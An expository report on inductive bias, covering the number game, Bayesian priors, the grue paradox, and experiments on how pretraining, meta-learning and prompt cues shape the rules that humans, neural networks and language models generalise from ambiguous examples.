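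The prior has to make rules with exceptions much less probable than plain ones. Suppose a learner considers only "powers of two" and the three versions that leave out 4, 32 or both, and starts out thinking all four rules equally probable. After the four examples, this learner gives only a 30% chance that the rule accepts 32. To be 95% sure that it does, the learner would have to start out thinking the plain rule more than 130 times as probable as each version with an exception.

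If the learner thought every possible set of numbers was equally probable, the size principle would give each of the 96 unseen numbers the same chance, about 48%. Mitchell's unbiased learner is in almost the same position. A person can use the size principle to choose among the hypotheses they find plausible, but the principle alone does not make 32 more plausible than 87.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for the first emerald dug up after that date.

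As with Occam's razor, what counts as simple depends on the language. In English, "grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. But suppose there is also a word "bleen", for objects that are blue and examined before the date, or green and not examined before it. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

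Goodman answered that people have used "green" in many successful predictions but have never used "grue". In this report's terms, he appeals to a rich prior. His answer describes what people do but does not justify it, because all those successes came before the date, when "grue" would have worked equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues' argument that experience alone cannot supply a bias applies here too.

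"Powers of two except 32" resembles "grue" because its exception is a case nobody has observed yet. But the observed emeralds support "green" and "grue" equally, whereas the four numbers slightly favour the rule with the exception over the ordinary one.

### Where the examples come from

The size principle depends on the program drawing its examples at random from the numbers it accepts. Suppose instead that the player names the numbers and the program answers yes or no. If the player names 16, 8, 2 and 64 and gets four yeses, all four are powers of two only because the player chose them. "Powers of two" and "even numbers" both predict four yeses with certainty, so the answers don't change the prior odds between them. The player would learn more by asking about 6, a disambiguating example because it is even but not a power of two.

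Four powers of two are even stronger evidence for the smaller rule, "powers of two", when a helpful teacher picks them than when they are drawn at random, because a teacher who had "even numbers" in mind would avoid showing those four.

People may rely on the size principle less than Tenenbaum's small study suggests. In a much larger dataset that Bigelow and Piantadosi published in 2016, 606 people gave yes/no judgements after seeing sets of one to four numbers, with 255 different sets in all. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared these answers with several versions of the Bayesian model, scoring each from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more disagreement. The standard model scored 0.36, or 0.30 after they adjusted its settings to fit people better. Without the size principle it scored 0.33, so the principle made little difference.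 A version that chose the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging scored 0.60, and one that ignored the prior scored 0.66.

The principle still has some effect in these data. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) found in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* that the more examples people saw, the more often their answers matched the smallest arithmetical rule that fit, though less consistently than the model's did.

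### Does the model only fit the prior afterwards?

A common criticism of Bayesian models of the mind is that researchers choose the hypotheses and the prior after they know how people behave. Nearly any pattern of answers would be reasonable given a suitable prior, so a good fit may show only that the model is flexible. In the number game, leaving the hypothesis "powers of two except 32" out of the model guarantees that its answer about 32 will match people's answers.

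Defenders can reply that Tenenbaum based his hypotheses on earlier data in which people had judged how similar the numbers from 0 to 9 are. Clustering these judgements produced groups that share an arithmetical property, such as 2, 4 and 8, and runs of neighbours, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. He extended both kinds of group to 100. He could then adjust only the share of the prior given to arithmetical rules and the typical length of an interval, and two adjustable numbers are too few to fit whatever people happen to say.

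Another reply is to test the model on answers not used to build it. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) did this in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, using 51 of Bigelow and Piantadosi's number sets. The correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers was 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then refitted the prior probability of every hypothesis to people's answers on 178 other sets. This gave the model more than 5,000 adjustable numbers, but the correlation on the 51 test sets rose only to 0.67, and by another measure the fit became slightly worse.

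So even with a freely adjustable prior, the model could not match whatever answers people gave. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for only 44% of the variation in people's answers, less than half the share the model accounted for with Tenenbaum's eight participants. The main weakness seems to be the list of hypotheses. When Lake and colleagues also let the model change how strongly each hypothesis favoured each number, the correlation rose to 0.78. It reached 0.81 with a neural network that they trained to imitate the Bayesian model and then fine-tuned on people's answers.

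The fine-tuned network predicts people's answers better where Tenenbaum's list of hypotheses was too mathematical. After 66 and 78, the Bayesian model assigns a probability of 53% to "multiples of six" and only 5% to "even numbers". People mostly overlooked multiples of six, and the network's predictions fit "even numbers" much better. After 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model assigns 89% to "multiples of eight", but people also accepted other even numbers, numbers ending in 8 and all the numbers in the eighties. They were evidently influenced by how the numbers are written. The critics are therefore right that the hypotheses reflect a researcher's idea of a sensible rule, although the model is not flexible enough to fit every possible result.

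Lake and colleagues also looked at an experiment by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman in which people learned which coloured shapes counted as "wudsy". When the rule was "the largest blue object in the set", people partly accepted blue objects that were not the largest. The fine-tuned network again used shorter rules than the Bayesian model did, which suggests that people's simplicity bias is stronger than the Bayesian model assumes.

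Some of this bias may not depend on experience. In an experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, people sorted objects that varied in shape, colour and size into two groups. Rules about a single feature were the easiest to learn, a rule about whether two features matched was harder, and parity on all three features was the hardest. The order of difficulty was the same for networks that Mingard and colleagues trained from scratch.

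### Language models as players

Language models are trained on text that mentions powers of two many times, so they have the information the number game requires. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested whether five models, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o, use it. They gave the models nearly the same question people had received and asked for a yes or no. Most of the models accepted far too many numbers. Llama-3-8B accepted 85%, compared with 24% for people, and only GPT-4o came slightly closer to the smallest fitting rule as it received more examples.

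GPT-4o could answer direct questions about whether a number was even, prime or a power of two almost perfectly, so ignorance of these properties does not explain its results. When the researchers listed each number's relevant properties in the prompt, for example that 64 is even, a square, a cube and a power of two, GPT-4o's preference for small rules closely matched people's. But these properties were the same kinds of rules that the researchers used to score the answers, so the prompt supplied much of the prior that people bring to the game themselves.

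Bazigaran and Sohn found the opposite error in o1-mini, a model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. After one example, it usually accepted that number and almost nothing else. With more examples it came closer to the Bayesian model, and with four it was about as close as people were. It relied almost entirely on arithmetical rules and showed little of people's preference for nearby numbers. The version of the Bayesian model that ignored the prior fitted o1-mini best and people worst.

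*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 psychology experiments. Larger and newer models agreed with people more closely, but this agreement improved more slowly than scores on mathematics and coding tests. On experiments presented as text, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers. When the researchers split the people into two groups, one group's averages accounted for 93% of the variation in the other's.

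In one of Wu and colleagues' examples from the number game, only 18% of people accept 41 after seeing 15, 39 and 35, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 accept it in every run. The number 41 is odd, like the three examples, but lies just outside their range. Wu and colleagues offer this case as an illustration and do not claim that it is typical. More generally, they report that a model tends to give the same answer each time, whereas people disagree with one another. A group of people therefore spreads its answers over several hypotheses even when each person has settled on one.

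Language models come closer to people on logical rules. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, report that language models predict people's answers at least as well as the best Bayesian models of the same task. Yet the two kinds of model make different predictions about which rules people are using. Two learners can give the same answers to most test questions and still have learned different rules, as Teney and colleagues' networks did with pictures.

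*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) treats the amount of data that language models need as evidence that they start without human-like inductive biases, but adds that pretraining can supply some of them. The number-game results fit this view if pretraining has given the models the arithmetic rules but not people's sense of which rule someone is likely to have in mind.

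### A video game without the familiar cues

In the number game, researchers have to infer people's prior from their answers. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, took parts of the prior away and measured how much worse people did. They built a simple game with platforms, ladders, spikes and an enemy, in which the player has to fetch a key and then reach a door. They told players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but did not tell them the goal.

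The researchers then changed the game's graphics so that particular kinds of knowledge no longer helped, but kept the layout and the shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time in minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
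| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, with every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues about objects hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time to finish to about three minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys. When all the visual cues were hidden, many people gave up before finishing, even though the researchers more than doubled the pay, so the 20-minute average may understate how hard that version was.

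In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When the key and door were both drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. The instructions didn't state the goal, so players of the original game had inferred it from the pictures.

Knowing what keys and ladders are for mattered less in the game than two more general assumptions: that anything that stands out from its background is worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants seem to acquire these assumptions before they learn what particular objects are for. They suggest that the earlier children acquire a piece of knowledge, the more it matters in the game, though they base this on only a few kinds of knowledge.

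People may also have taken longer because the altered pictures were harder to make out. To check this, the researchers used a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward, with no prior knowledge of keys or ladders. The full game was too hard for it, so it played a smaller game with matching changes to the graphics. Replacing objects with plain blocks, adding decoys or filling the empty space with textures did not significantly change how long it took. This suggests that people slowed down because they could no longer use what they knew. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because people had played a different game and the averages include only successful runs, five for each version.

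The learner did need almost twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, so one of the two general assumptions, that similar things look alike, was built into the learner's design.

On an early version of the small game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal graphics and 6,500 without the familiar pictures. The learning algorithm needed about 4 million in both cases, roughly 600 times as many as people needed without the pictures. People still had a great deal of other knowledge to use, including that things fall, that the arrow keys move a character and that games have goals.

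This knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, players could see a robot and a princess but not the hidden rewards. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

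## The same network with different amounts of prior experience

A person and a game-playing program differ in many ways besides what they know, so comparing them cannot show the effect of experience alone. Researchers can make a cleaner comparison with neural networks by varying what copies of one design learn beforehand, then giving every copy the same ambiguous task.

### Two rules for the same sentences

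Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, used RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words in text. They pretrained twelve versions from scratch on Wikipedia articles and books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also used the public release of RoBERTa, which they estimate had seen about 30 billion words.

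They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes. In every task, two rules fit all the training sentences. One was a linguistic rule, which depends on grammar. The other was a surface rule, which depends on something visible in the string of words, such as its length or whether it contains a particular word. Pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features gave twenty tasks.

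In one task, the linguistic rule is that the main verb is in the "-ing" form, and the surface rule is that the sentence contains "the".

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form? | Contains "the"? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no | 0 |
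| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no | 1 |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes | 0 |

The test sentences are disambiguating examples, because the two rules give opposite answers on them. All four sentences contain exactly one verb ending in "-ing", so a model cannot follow the linguistic rule just by looking for those letters. It has to identify the main verb. The sentences sound strange because a program built them from templates. The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so memorising a word's position would not help.

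For each model, Warstadt and colleagues calculated a *linguistic bias score*, the correlation between the model's answers on the test sentences and the answers the linguistic rule gives. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic rule, −1 means it always followed the surface rule, and 0 means it favoured neither.

A model might follow the surface rule simply because it cannot detect the linguistic feature. To check, the researchers also fine-tuned every model on unambiguous tasks, one for each of the nine features. Most models, even those pretrained on little text, did almost perfectly on most features. But models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two linguistic features: whether the sentence has an adjective, and a grammatical difference like that between "Sue is eager to sleep" and "Sue is likely to sleep". The researchers left out the results of any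 model that failed the check for a feature, so the remaining results came from models that could detect both features and could have used either.

When every training sentence fit both rules, all the models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly chose the surface rule. Only the public model tended to choose the linguistic rule, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time. The researchers then replaced a few of the roughly 10,000 training sentences with disambiguating ones, which fit only the linguistic rule.

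| Words of pretraining | Rule chosen without help | Disambiguating examples needed to change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | More than 100 |
| 10 million | Surface | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Surface | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Often linguistic | Few or none |

Learning to detect a feature therefore took much less text than learning to prefer it. A model with 10 million words of pretraining could already tell whether the main verb was in the "-ing" form, but it normally used this only if the examples ruled out an easier feature. After the same fine-tuning, this model and the public one would give opposite answers to many new sentences, even though they would seem to have much the same knowledge of grammar if judged by what they could detect.

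The strength of the preference also depended on the surface feature. Most of the models ignored sentence length and chose the linguistic rule even without disambiguating examples. But they strongly preferred a rule about whether each word started with a capital letter, as in a title. When that rule competed with one about irregular past-tense verbs, the public model needed only 10 disambiguating examples to choose the verb rule, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The models trained on 1 million words eventually stopped using the capitalization rule but never used the verb rule. When the surface rule was about "the", only the public model usually chose the linguistic rule without disambiguating examples, even though the presence of "the" predicted every training label.

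The other models kept following the surface rule for much longer than Bayes' rule would suggest. Even if one label in ten were wrong, ten disambiguating examples would multiply the odds in favour of the linguistic rule by about 3.5 billion, yet the billion-word models still mostly followed the surface rule after ten. Their initial preference for the surface rule was probably not strong enough to explain this. A network that follows the surface rule already gets 99.9% of such a training set right, and it can memorise the other ten sentences without giving up the rule.

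The comparison does not perfectly isolate the amount of text. Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks for the smaller datasets, since a large network trained on little text tends to memorise it. The public model learned from news and web pages as well as encyclopedia articles and books. It was the only model pretrained on more than a billion words, so the evidence that a linguistic preference appears between 1 billion and 30 billion words comes from a single network. The steady fall in the number of disambiguating examples needed is better evidence, because it appears among the twelve models with the same sources of text. All these results come from fine-tuning, so they may not hold for models that receive the ambiguous examples in a prompt.

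### Giving a network a chosen prior

Pretraining on text changes a network's bias only as a by-product of learning to predict words. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) instead wrote down a prior first and then trained a network to have it. The paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

McCoy and Griffiths used a prior over *formal languages*, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" gives the language AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. If A stands for a preposition and B for a noun phrase, this is the pattern of "under the vase on the table in the library". They built the rules from a few basic operations, such as joining two pieces, choosing between them or repeating a piece. Rules that need fewer operations have a higher prior probability,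 so the prior is a simplicity bias with an explicitly chosen description language.

The researchers could not put such a prior into a network directly, so they drew 25,000 languages at random from it and then drew strings from each language. Each language's chance of being drawn matched its prior probability, so simple languages came up often and complicated ones rarely.

The last step was *meta-learning*, in which a system practises on many tasks to learn new ones more easily. The network began with random weights. For each language, the researchers made a temporary copy of the network, trained the copy on between 10 and 200 strings, and tested it on other strings from the same language. They then discarded the copy and adjusted the original network's weights so that a new copy would make fewer mistakes after the same training. Starting from these adjusted weights, a network needs only a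 little training on a new language to learn the rules that the prior favours. McCoy and Griffiths call a network with these starting weights *prior-trained*.

The prior-trained network and a standard network, which had the same design but random starting weights, each learned 56 formal languages that had not appeared in the meta-learning, from between 1 and 10,000 strings per language. To reach the same accuracy, the standard network needed about ten times as many strings as a Bayesian program that Yang and Piantadosi had written for these languages. The prior-trained network needed nearly as few as the Bayesian program. It took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian program took between a minute and a week.

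The prior-trained network and the Bayesian program did not have exactly the same prior. McCoy and Griffiths chose different operations because 94% of the languages in a sample from Yang and Piantadosi's prior contained only one string, and such languages would have taught a network very little. This difference does not affect the comparison between the two networks, because only their starting weights differed.

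McCoy and Griffiths also pretrained a network in the ordinary way, by having it predict the next symbol in the same strings from 25,000 languages. It did substantially worse than the meta-learned network, so the benefit did not come simply from having seen the languages. Ordinary pretraining adjusts the weights to predict the data at hand, while meta-learning adjusts them according to how well a copy of the network does after further training, which is closer to what a learner needs when it meets a new task.

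### The same prior on English

English has far more structure than these formal languages, and there is usually far more data to learn it from. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, then measured each network's *perplexity* on new text. Perplexity is lower when the network predicts the text better. A perplexity of 20 means the network is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words.

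| Share of the text | Units in each hidden layer | Standard network | Prior-trained network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thirty-second | 64 | 57.4 | 51.2 | 11% |
| Half | 1,024 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 3% |
| All | 1,024 | 19.75 | 19.67 | 0.4% |

When the network was trained on all the text, the prior made almost no difference, as Bayes' rule would suggest. The first row shows the largest improvement the researchers found.

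The prior also helped little when a large network was trained on only a small amount of text. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a network needs training on some English before it can apply a prior it learned from formal languages. Those languages had at most ten symbols, while the parents' speech had 17,096 different words, so the researchers had to replace the network's first and last layers with random ones. A larger network has more weights to readjust after this replacement.

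The prior had clearer effects on patterns that resemble its operations. One is recursion, in which a phrase can contain another phrase of the same kind. In "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", each extra phrase separates "book" further from "is". The researchers tested whether a network gave "is blue" a higher probability there than after "The book was on the chair in the room by the kitchen", where it is ungrammatical. As they added phrases, the prior-trained network usually stayed accurate longer than the standard one. On one set of grammar tests, which used sentences with plausible meanings, the two networks scored almost the same, 73.3% and 73.2%, when the researchers left out the questions about recursion.

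Another operation in the prior makes two parts of a string match. English sentences rarely contain such matching parts, but 2.8% of the sentences in the parents' speech repeated the previous sentence exactly. After seeing a sentence once, both networks assigned it a higher probability the second time, and the effect was larger in the prior-trained network.

A 21-kilobyte program generated all the data that gave the network its prior, while the usual pretraining datasets contain hundreds of gigabytes of text. As with the manager's sentence in the shop, a short description of the possible tasks can save a learner many examples. But someone has to know what to put in the description, whereas pretraining on text does not require anyone to write down the prior.

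### A rule the prior makes unlikely

In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) applied the method to rules about objects with yes/no features. Their prior favours short logical formulas, such as "green or triangle". They drew 10,000 rules from this prior for meta-learning. Each rule sorted the sixteen possible objects with four features, just as the shop's rules sort sixteen possible orders.

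The first test used an experiment in which people had learned to sort nine of the sixteen objects into categories A and B and then judged all sixteen. The prior-trained network's predictions accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers, and the standard network's predictions accounted for none. The standard network gave every object a 52% chance of belonging to category A, including the nine it had trained on, so it had learned almost nothing from its brief training. The comparison therefore shows how much faster the prior-trained network learned, but not which rule the standard network would have learned with longer training. Mingard and colleagues trained networks until they fit every label, and those networks were clearly more likely to learn some rules than others.

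In another experiment, an object belonged to category A if its third and fourth features matched, which is the same form as the shop's matching-address rule. People saw eight labeled objects, and the first and second features each predicted six of the eight labels correctly alone. After practice, people mostly followed the matching rule on the eight objects they had not seen.

The prior-trained network gave the correct label to each of the eight training objects with at least 96% confidence, but on all eight new objects it leaned towards the opposite category from people. Its answers seem to have depended on the first two features. On average, it gave new objects a 72.5% chance of being in category A if they had both features, 46% if they had one and 23% if they had neither.

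Marinescu and colleagues think the cause was the low prior probability of the matching rule. The rule is long when written as a formula ("third and fourth both yes, or third and fourth both no"), so few rules like it would have appeared among the 10,000 in the network's meta-learning. A Bayesian model with the same prior accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers in this experiment, compared with 56% for the network. The Bayesian model could calculate what followed from the examples even when a rule had a low prior probability. The network had only an approximation of the prior, learned from samples, which was apparently poor where samples were scarce.

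### When a learned bias carries over

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) gives conditions under which a bias learned on some tasks will help on others. Baxter assumes that the tasks come from an *environment*, a probability distribution Q over possible tasks. For example, recognising one particular person's face is a task, and the environment might consist of all such tasks.

The learner begins with a family of hypothesis spaces, each of which is a set of hypotheses it could restrict itself to. It draws n tasks from the environment, sees m examples of each, and looks for a space H that contains a good hypothesis for every task. The aim is to make this quantity small:

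er(H) = the average, over tasks drawn from Q, of the lowest error that any hypothesis in H achieves on the task

Suppose the new employee's company owns many shops. Each has its own shipping rule, but all the rules depend on the same two of the four features. The family contains six spaces, one for each pair of features, and each space has sixteen rules. After working in several shops, the employee knows which pair matters. In the next shop, only sixteen rules are possible instead of 70, so four well-chosen orders are enough to identify the right one.

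Baxter proves that if a learner sees enough tasks and enough examples of each, a hypothesis space that does well on those tasks will, with high probability, do almost as well on average on new tasks from the same environment. The proof requires the family of possible spaces to be limited in a precise sense, so someone still has to choose the family.

Learning several tasks together also reduces the number of examples needed for each. When the learner has to find useful features for a neural network, the number per task grows no faster than

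a + b/n

where a is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, b measures how many sets of features are possible, and n is the number of tasks. If a is 10 and b is 1,000, then, ignoring constant factors, a single task needs 1,010 examples, each of ten tasks needs 110, and each of a hundred tasks needs 20. The total number of examples still goes up, from 1,010 to 2,000, but the next task can start with the features already known. Baxter cites an experiment in which a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then successfully used it to learn 2,600 others.

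Baxter's theorem covers only new tasks from the same environment. If one of the company's shops uses a feature outside the usual pair, the employee's learned bias excludes that shop's rule, and more orders will not help. Similarly, English is outside the environment of formal languages, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the prior to help there. The prior helped mainly where English and the formal languages shared a pattern, such as recursion. It did little harm elsewhere, because a network's starting weights make some hypotheses easier to reach without excluding the rest.

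Even within an environment, the guarantee applies only to the average error across tasks. If the best available hypothesis for each task has an error of 2% on average, up to one task in ten could still have an error of 20% or more. The matching rule is a plausible example. It was in the environment from which Marinescu and colleagues drew their rules, but it was rare, so failing on it would hardly have affected the average.

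Language-model pretraining fits Baxter's account less neatly. RoBERTa was pretrained on one task, predicting hidden words, and the later sentence-classification tasks did not come from the same distribution of tasks. Whether pretraining helps depends on how much the tasks have in common and on whether fine-tuning uses what the network has learned.

### Four regimes of fine-tuning

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, show that the same pretraining can strongly influence how a network learns a later task or have no effect, depending on the network's starting weights. They derived this for *diagonal linear networks*, which are simple enough to analyse exactly.

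Such a network outputs a weighted sum of its input features. Each feature's coefficient is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight, with a second pair of weights to allow negative coefficients. Every feature is available to the network from the beginning, so pretraining can only change which features it prefers. RoBERTa needed more text to learn which features to prefer than to learn to detect them.

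The researchers pretrain the network on one task, keep the first-layer weights, reset the second-layer weights to a chosen size, and fine-tune it on another task. If there are fewer examples than features, many sets of coefficients fit. Training finds the set with the lowest total penalty, where each feature's penalty depends on its new coefficient and on a number k, given by

√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + γ²

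Here b is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, and c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining. The number λ runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the first layer started with larger weights than the second. The size of the second-layer weights after the reset is γ. A larger k lowers the penalty for using a feature.

Suppose c is 0.001 and both λ and γ are 0. The penalty for giving a feature a coefficient of 1 in the new task is then about 38 times as large for a feature that pretraining left at zero as for one that ended pretraining with a coefficient of about 3.2. The network will therefore use pretrained features wherever they can explain the examples. If c is 100 instead, the two penalties differ by less than a tenth of a percent. The network has learned the first task equally well, but what it learned no longer affects what it learns from the second.

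Anguita and colleagues describe four regimes, including *rich* and *lazy* ones. In a rich regime, the network changes its features to suit the new task and tends toward solutions that use only a few of them. Its features stay nearly fixed in a lazy regime, where it tends to rely a little on each of many features.

| Regime | What fine-tuning favours | Does the pretrained prior matter? | When it occurs |
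|---|---|---|---|
| I. Rich, independent of pretraining | A few features, old or new | No | The first layer starts much smaller than the second, and the reset weights are near zero |
| II. Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Features that were strong in pretraining | Yes | The weights start small overall, with nearly all their size in the first layer |
| III. Lazy, independent of pretraining | Many features, old or new | No | The weights start very large, or the reset makes the second layer very large |
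| IV. Rich, dependent on pretraining | A few features, preferably old ones | Yes, but less than in II | The weights start small, with the balance between layers somewhere between I and II |

In regime I, the penalty is the sum of the coefficients' sizes, which favours solutions with many coefficients at zero. In regime III, it is the sum of their squares, which favours solutions with coefficients spread over many features. Regime II also uses squares but divides each one by the size of that feature's pretrained coefficient, so a feature that was twice as strong in pretraining is penalized half as much for the same coefficient.

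Regime IV is a compromise, because a network cannot prefer both few features and pretrained features as strongly as possible. The researchers measure the first preference by how the penalty grows with a coefficient, from 1 (in proportion to it) to 2 (in proportion to its square). They measure the second by how the penalty changes with the pretrained coefficient, from 0 (pretraining makes no difference) to −1 (doubling the pretrained coefficient halves the penalty). The two numbers always add up to at least 1, so a network at −1 on the second measure must be at 2 on the first, where it has no preference for using few features.

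The best regime depends on which features the tasks share. When the new task used none of the pretrained features, a network close to regime I made the smallest errors, because a preference for old features could only increase the error. When the new task used exactly the same features, regime II was best. When it used only some of them, regime IV was best, because the network had to select a few of the features it already favored. A prior that has no effect is therefore sometimes an advantage, although in regime III the network benefits neither from shared features nor from tasks that need few features.

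These comparisons assume that the network had enough pretraining data to learn the first task perfectly. With very little pretraining data, the balance between the layers hardly mattered, because the network had learned too little to reuse. With somewhat more, starting the first layer smaller could help even when both tasks used the same features, because the network could then correct what it had learned imperfectly. Part of the calculation relies on a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but its predictions agreed with the results when the researchers trained diagonal networks.

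They then tried the same changes on a ResNet, a common type of image network. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in a collection of small photographs and fine-tuned it on the other two. They repeated this for fifty random choices of classes. In line with the theory, the network did better on the new classes when its early layers started with smaller weights than usual, and worse when all its weights started larger. Starting the early layers with smaller weights also helped when the new task was to tell apart digits in photographs, and in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic.

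These experiments are good evidence that the scale of the starting weights affects how well a network learns after pretraining. They are weaker evidence for the advice on which regime to choose, because the researchers could not control how many features the photograph tasks shared or how many each task needed. The exact results also apply only to networks that output a weighted sum of fixed features, so they cannot predict the unexpected behaviour that narrow fine-tuning sometimes produces in large language models.

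## Language models given ambiguous examples and an instruction

Someone who puts a few labelled examples in a prompt relies on the preferences the model acquired in pretraining and on anything else in the prompt, such as an instruction. Warstadt and colleagues could fine-tune on about 10,000 sentences, but prompts to early large language models had room for only a dozen or two.

### Sentiment or topic

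In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Davinci was only pretrained on text, while text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions.

Each prompt contained sixteen texts labelled 0 or 1, and two rules fitted all sixteen labels. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the labels could stand for sentiment or topic. The researchers then gave the model 1,200 texts that the two rules would label differently, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how often its answers followed each rule. A model with no preference would follow each rule half the time. They repeated this with three random sets of sixteen texts for each pair of rules.

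They used four kinds of text. For each, the default rule was the one the dataset's makers intended, and the alternative rules relied on other features that could also explain the labels.

| Default rule | Some of the alternatives | Davinci follows the default | Text-davinci-002 follows the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the review positive? | Topic, length, final punctuation mark | 89.3% | 97.3% |
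| Is the comment toxic? | Group mentioned, length, capital letters | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Does one sentence imply the other? | Genre, length, shared words | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Is the answer to the question yes? | Question word, length of the passage | 38.2% | 73.4% |

Both models had a strong bias toward sentiment, even over rules that are much easier to program, such as checking whether a review ends in an exclamation mark. Sentiment is probably the more readily available feature for a model trained on a lot of opinionated text. The exception was topic, where davinci followed sentiment only 56% of the time.

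On sentence pairs and questions, the two models usually generalised in opposite ways from the same prompts. Si and colleagues suggest that the instruction training may have included similar tasks. If so, text-davinci-002 favoured the default rules because it had been trained to use them.

### Four ways to point at the intended rule

The researchers then tried to steer the models with four changes to the prompt, one at a time. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words, such as "short" and "long". They put an instruction at the top that described the intended rule. They added a fixed explanation to each example, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark." Finally, they replaced eight of the sixteen examples with disambiguating ones.

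The first row below gives the share of answers that followed the intended rule without help, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. The figures for the default rules leave out reviews because both models already followed sentiment.

| Addition to the prompt | Davinci, towards the default | Text-davinci-002, towards the default | Davinci, towards an alternative | Text-davinci-002, towards an alternative |
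|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Eight disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions barely helped davinci. They helped text-davinci-002 considerably, but when the instruction described an alternative rule, the model followed that rule only about 55% of the time. This figure is an average, and the rate varied widely between rules. The next table shows the rate for some of the alternatives.

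| Intended rule | No help | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of the review | 7.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Length of the review | 1.4% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 23.9% |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% | 2.0% |
| Question word ("is" or "do") | 20.3% | 99.9% | 16.5% | 60.6% | 31.1% |

The instruction about punctuation specified the answer for each of the two marks, yet the model followed it only about 15% of the time. On the same task, an instruction raised davinci's figure from 1.7% to 2.0%.

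The disambiguating examples for punctuation had even less effect. With eight of them in the prompt, sentiment predicts only half of the sixteen labels correctly, no better than chance, but text-davinci-002 still followed sentiment on 98% of the test reviews. Like most of Warstadt and colleagues' models, it kept applying its preferred rule after far more counterexamples than Bayesian updating would suggest.

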